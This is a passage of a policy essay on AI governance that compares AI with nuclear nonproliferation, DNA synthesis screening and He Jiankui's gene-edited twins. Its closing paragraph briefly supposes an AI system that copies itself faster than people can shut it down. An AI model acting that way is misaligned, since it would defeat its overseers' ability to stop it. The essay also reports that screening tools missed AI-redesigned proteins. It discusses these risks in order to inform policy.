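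Others think the two technologies are too different for the comparison to hold. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and summarises the critics' objections. Stewart (2023) objects that AI is digital and hard to detect, and Klyman and Piliero (2024) that it has uses throughout the economy and that private companies do much of the work. Hatz replies that nuclear history can be useful even where the comparison fails, because it helps to know that a policy that worked for uranium would not work for software.

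Chips are clearly easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because fewer companies are involved in making them. Belfield notes that each type of sensitive equipment on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But chips aren't radioactive, so border detectors that might find smuggled uranium would miss them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) also acknowledges that chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because chips process data, much as centrifuges process uranium. The same chips can train one model after another.

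The amount of material a nuclear weapon needs depends on physics, and the IAEA has used the same reference quantities since the 1970s. The computing power needed for a given AI ability, however, falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to the estimates given earlier. A country that stopped importing chips would therefore still get closer to a dangerous ability each year using the chips it already had. Belfield says his proposals would be much less attractive if training methods improved a great deal or if developers could train models across scattered sites, and both are happening.

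The largest difference between enriched uranium and AI models is that models can be copied. A state that gives away enriched uranium has less of it, and the recipient can't make more without its own enrichment plant. Even works that take the nuclear comparison seriously, such as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), accept that model weights have no such physical limits. Inspectors can also verify that a country has shipped its uranium abroad, as they did with Libya, but not that it has deleted every copy of a file.

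The buildings are more alike, because a frontier data centre, like an enrichment plant, is expensive, employs many people and is hard to hide from a determined search. But Iraq and Syria kept nuclear projects secret for a time, and researchers cannot rule out that a state could hide 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips. Inspections could therefore work about as well for frontier training as they have for nuclear weapons, if governments agreed to them.

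Giving up nuclear weapons cost most countries little economically. Nuclear power stations generally run on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, so the treaty could offer members electricity without weapons. The useful and dangerous parts of AI are much harder to separate. A country that did not build frontier AI would have to rely on someone else's models, much as Japan relies on American protection, and the Fable shutdown showed how unreliable that access could be.

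Only states have built nuclear weapons. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda wanted them but failed to get them, although Selden thought after 2001 that a terrorist group with great technical skill and plenty of resources might succeed. Most frontier AI models, by contrast, are built by companies, and the number of groups that can train a given model grows as the cost falls. Nuclear weapons were also easier to limit because most states capable of building a bomb didn't want one badly enough to accept the political consequences, whereas nearly every large company and government wants the most capable AI system it can get.

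Nuclear limits failed to stop North Korea and three countries that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty from getting the bomb, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Part of the reason is that a state with a bomb also has cities that an enemy could destroy in return. That threat would do little to deter a small group that has copied an AI model and whose location may be unknown.

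Of the five treaty members that CSIS lists as having cheated, only North Korea is known to have built a weapon. Stopping four out of five violators would be a great success for AI if it becomes dangerous only when many people misuse it, or if lawful systems can contain a few unconstrained ones, but it would fall far short if one system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

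## Screened DNA orders and the gene-edited children of 2018

Some dangerous work in biology, unlike a bomb programme, needs only an ordinary laboratory, and thousands of people know how to do it. Companies that make DNA check orders to keep the genes of dangerous viruses from the wrong buyers. The ban on editing the genes of future children, by contrast, relies mostly on professional norms and on punishing people who break them, as China did with the scientist He Jiankui.

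### What DNA suppliers check

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a supplier that makes the molecule and mails it back. In 2002 researchers made an infectious virus from synthetic DNA for the first time, at more than $10 a letter. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

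That first virus was polio, and Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that it prompted companies to start checking orders. Screening software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, the supplier looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Some suppliers do all this themselves and others pay a specialist firm.

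Many of the larger suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to follow a common screening protocol. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls this "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Suppliers that screen spend money, delay some orders and occasionally turn customers away, so they may lose sales to competitors that don't. For this reason, Gammack and other suppliers want the government to regulate them.

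*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports public evidence of screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. The true number is probably higher, because a company can screen without advertising it. Most large suppliers screen, while small ones are inconsistent, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The share of DNA orders that are screened is therefore likely to be much larger than 69 in 700. But the share of suppliers that screen is the more useful figure, because a person who wants dangerous DNA needs only one careless supplier.

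### Which rules are binding

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Must suppliers screen? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of 5 November 2026 for buyers with federal research money, in full force from October 2027 | Only if they want to sell to those buyers |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Not yet, but all would have to, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
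| United Kingdom | Government guidance from October 2024 | No |
| China | No national rules on screening | No, though large suppliers such as BGI have joined the consortium |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that was also tied to federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes the new terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must run every order of 50 letters or more through software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

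A researcher who buys elsewhere can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their staff order. This is probably a better deterrent than a long prison sentence, since a university's purchasing office sees every invoice.

The policy does not cover people who pay with private money, including criminals. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start. A licensing scheme for AI developers has the same weakness, because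 it constrains only those who apply.

Two bills in Congress would extend screening to every supplier that sells in the United States. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter asking for such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Both bills will lapse with this Congress unless they pass within weeks, and NTI is already aiming for the next Congress.

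A law covering the whole American market would also affect foreign suppliers. American buyers account for 30 to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep those customers. The November policy has less influence on foreign suppliers because it covers only part of the American market. Suppliers with no American customers could ignore both the law and the policy.

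### Two tests of screening

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a test of DNA suppliers in his 2024 testimony to a Senate committee, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. With the FBI's approval, his team ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. He reported that 36 of them shipped DNA.

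According to Zakaria and colleagues, 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test were among the 36, so 24 of the 25 other suppliers must have been too. Membership of the consortium made almost no difference. All the orders and shipments were legal. Esvelt told the senators that the companies don't want to sell harmful DNA to anyone unauthorised, but that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

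The result covers only one virus, and Esvelt acknowledges that the 1918 strain might not cause a pandemic today. It also predates the November policy, under which NIST will test suppliers and their software itself. But 36 of 38 firms is far too many to blame on carelessness at a few.

The second test looked at the software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used freely available AI programs to redesign proteins of concern, and found that suppliers' screening tools could not reliably detect the new versions. They then helped develop and distribute patches, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work. The study took place entirely on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. According to Zakaria and colleagues, later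 tests found that the updated products still vary in how well they perform.

The second result is more encouraging than the first because researchers found the weakness before any known attacker used it, and suppliers could install the fix like any other software update. However, the fix only helps at suppliers that screen their orders.

Unlike any of the limits on AI developers, screening can also work no matter who built the AI system that helped design a pathogen or whether anyone removed its safeguards, because the design is harmless until somebody turns it into a molecule. A DNA supplier can refuse an order from someone using an altered copy of Kimi K3 as easily as one from someone using a textbook.

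### How close to everyone?

Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on biological security, aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. The other 28%, about 200 companies at today's count, would fill it.

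A buyer needs only one of the two hundred weak suppliers, so Monrad and colleagues also want buyers to be unable to tell which suppliers are weak. A buyer choosing blindly would then have a 72% chance of alerting a supplier on the first attempt, and each further attempt would add to the risk. This works only if the supplier reports the order and the police follow it up, because a buyer who is merely refused can try the next supplier. The reporting rules in the November policy may therefore matter as much as the screening.

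Benchtop synthesisers are harder to cover because they make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Under the November policy, federally funded researchers may only buy machines that won't run a job unless a verified screening service has authorised it, with limited exceptions for working offline. The EU's proposal would also require screening functions in the machines. However, the American rule applies only to new machines. Many older ones are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

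As with the AI chips that would have to report their location, this gap should shrink as old hardware wears out, provided someone ensures that new machines comply. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full time on securing these machines.

The government is short of money too. 王 quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but says NIST has a lot to do in very little time and may not get the funds. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that someone could make a dangerous pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA, and she also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Even Monrad and colleagues, who have long championed screening, accept that new technology could make it less reliable than they had hoped.

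### He Jiankui's experiment

Scientists learned to edit genes cheaply in the early 2010s with a tool called CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. Most of them agreed that nobody should yet use it to make a baby. When a cell in an embryo is edited, every cell that descends from it carries the change, possibly including eggs or sperm, so the child may pass it on. An international summit in December 2015 declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Since 2003, China's health ministry had forbidden fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos, but no criminal law specifically covered the practice.

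He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. From 2017 he recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people are born with a mutation in this gene that protects them from those strains. Twin girls, known by the pseudonyms Lulu and Nana, were born in the autumn of 2018, and a third child was born in 2019.

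The medical case for the edits was weak. Fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. He Jiankui's edits didn't match the natural mutation that protects against HIV, and one twin seems to have kept a working copy of the gene, so she probably has little or no protection. Nobody knows how the edits will affect the girls over their lifetimes.

Journalists, not regulators, revealed the experiment. On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported finding documents about it in a Chinese clinical trial registry, and the Associated Press published an account of the births within hours. He had been preparing to announce the births himself and had already recorded videos for YouTube. On 28 November he defended the work before several hundred scientists at a second summit, in Hong Kong.

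Several American scientists had known about his plans, or even about the pregnancy, for months. Some had tried to talk him out of it, but none had spoken out publicly. Their silence is a reason to doubt that insiders would expose a secret AI project, as Scher and colleagues hope. The scientists faced no danger for speaking up, and most of them disapproved of the work, but they had no obvious authority to tell and no duty to report it.

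The university dismissed He in January 2019. On 30 December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. It found that he and two colleagues, who received lighter sentences, had forged an ethics approval. The charge was practising medicine without a licence, because prosecutors had no offence that fitted the case better. He left prison in April 2022 and returned to research on gene editing.

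China then filled the gap in its law by making it a crime, from March 2021, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Chinese guidelines from 2024 also prohibit clinical research on heritable editing. Since 2015, the US Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Britain permits editing embryos for research but not implanting them.

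### Did the norm hold?

In June 2019, while the Chinese case was still open, the Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos too. The Russian health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. By the end of 2025, seven years after the twins were born, nobody had publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo.

Thousands of fertility clinics have the basic equipment and staff, so one known violator in all that time is a good record. It is harder to say how much of this is due to He's punishment, because few parents need embryo editing. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. The nuclear treaty's effect is hard to judge for the same reason, since some countries that obeyed it never wanted nuclear weapons.

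The norm now faces a harder test because investors are interested. At least three American companies were working towards heritable editing in 2025. The best funded, Preventive in San Francisco, announced about $30 million in funding that October. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive said it would first find out whether editing can be made safe, and would not hurry to try it in people. Manhattan Genomics, founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, planned to start with animals. Bootstrap Bio was interested in enhancing children as well as preventing disease.

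None of the three had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025, and research in animals is legal. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked at places where editing embryos for reproduction might be allowed, including the United Arab Emirates. Khan's associates used Dubai and Malaysia in much the same way. In May 2025, a group of scientific and industry bodies responded to the growing interest by calling for a ten-year worldwide moratorium, which would have no more legal force than the declaration He Jiankui ignored.

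### When one violation is too many

He Jiankui's experiment seriously wronged three children and their families. The world could still absorb the failure, because so few people were affected and any descendants who inherit the changes will be born over decades. That left time to investigate, convict the people responsible and rewrite the law before anyone repeated the experiment.

Punishment after the fact works well under these conditions. It cannot undo the first offence, but it can discourage another, and the harm done in the meantime stays small. A dangerous virus copies itself in days, which leaves no time for this approach. If the first violation kills millions, even a severe sentence comes too late to do much good. The rabbits that Thomas Austin released in Australia were an early and much milder example of harm that spreads by reproduction.

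If 1,000 people are able to commit a certain violation, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, there will be an average of one violation a year. If norms and penalties cut each person's chance by 90%, to 0.01%, which would be an outstanding success by the standards of criminal law, the average will fall to one violation every ten years.

If each violation harms three children, the average falls from three children harmed a year to three a decade. Most people would say the rule works. But if each violation releases a virus that kills a million people, an average of 100,000 people a year would still die under the same rule. Cutting that to 100 would require each person's yearly chance of breaking the rule to fall to one in ten million. No known penalty deters people that well, even leaving aside Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

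Rules against the second kind of violation therefore have to work before the act, by keeping the means from people or by catching them while they prepare. DNA screening attempts both. Its record so far is poor, as the 36 shipments show, but it at least intervenes before the act, and a stronger law against making pandemic viruses would not be a substitute for that.

He Jiankui was also unusually easy to catch. He wanted credit, so he registered his trial, hired a publicist and booked a place at a conference. Like the optimists in the unilateralist's curse, he seems to have believed he was doing good and that others would come to agree. A person who intends harm has no reason to publish, so the authorities might not learn of the project until it had hurt people.

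Misuse of AI includes violations of both kinds. If a hobbyist alters a downloaded model to write abusive messages, or a small gang uses one for fraud, courts can deal with the harm afterwards, and punishing some offenders may keep the total tolerable. An AI system that helps someone start a pandemic, or that copies itself faster than people can shut it down, would be the same kind of violation as the virus. Lawmakers cannot tell from a download which kind of misuse might follow, because the same file could be used for either.
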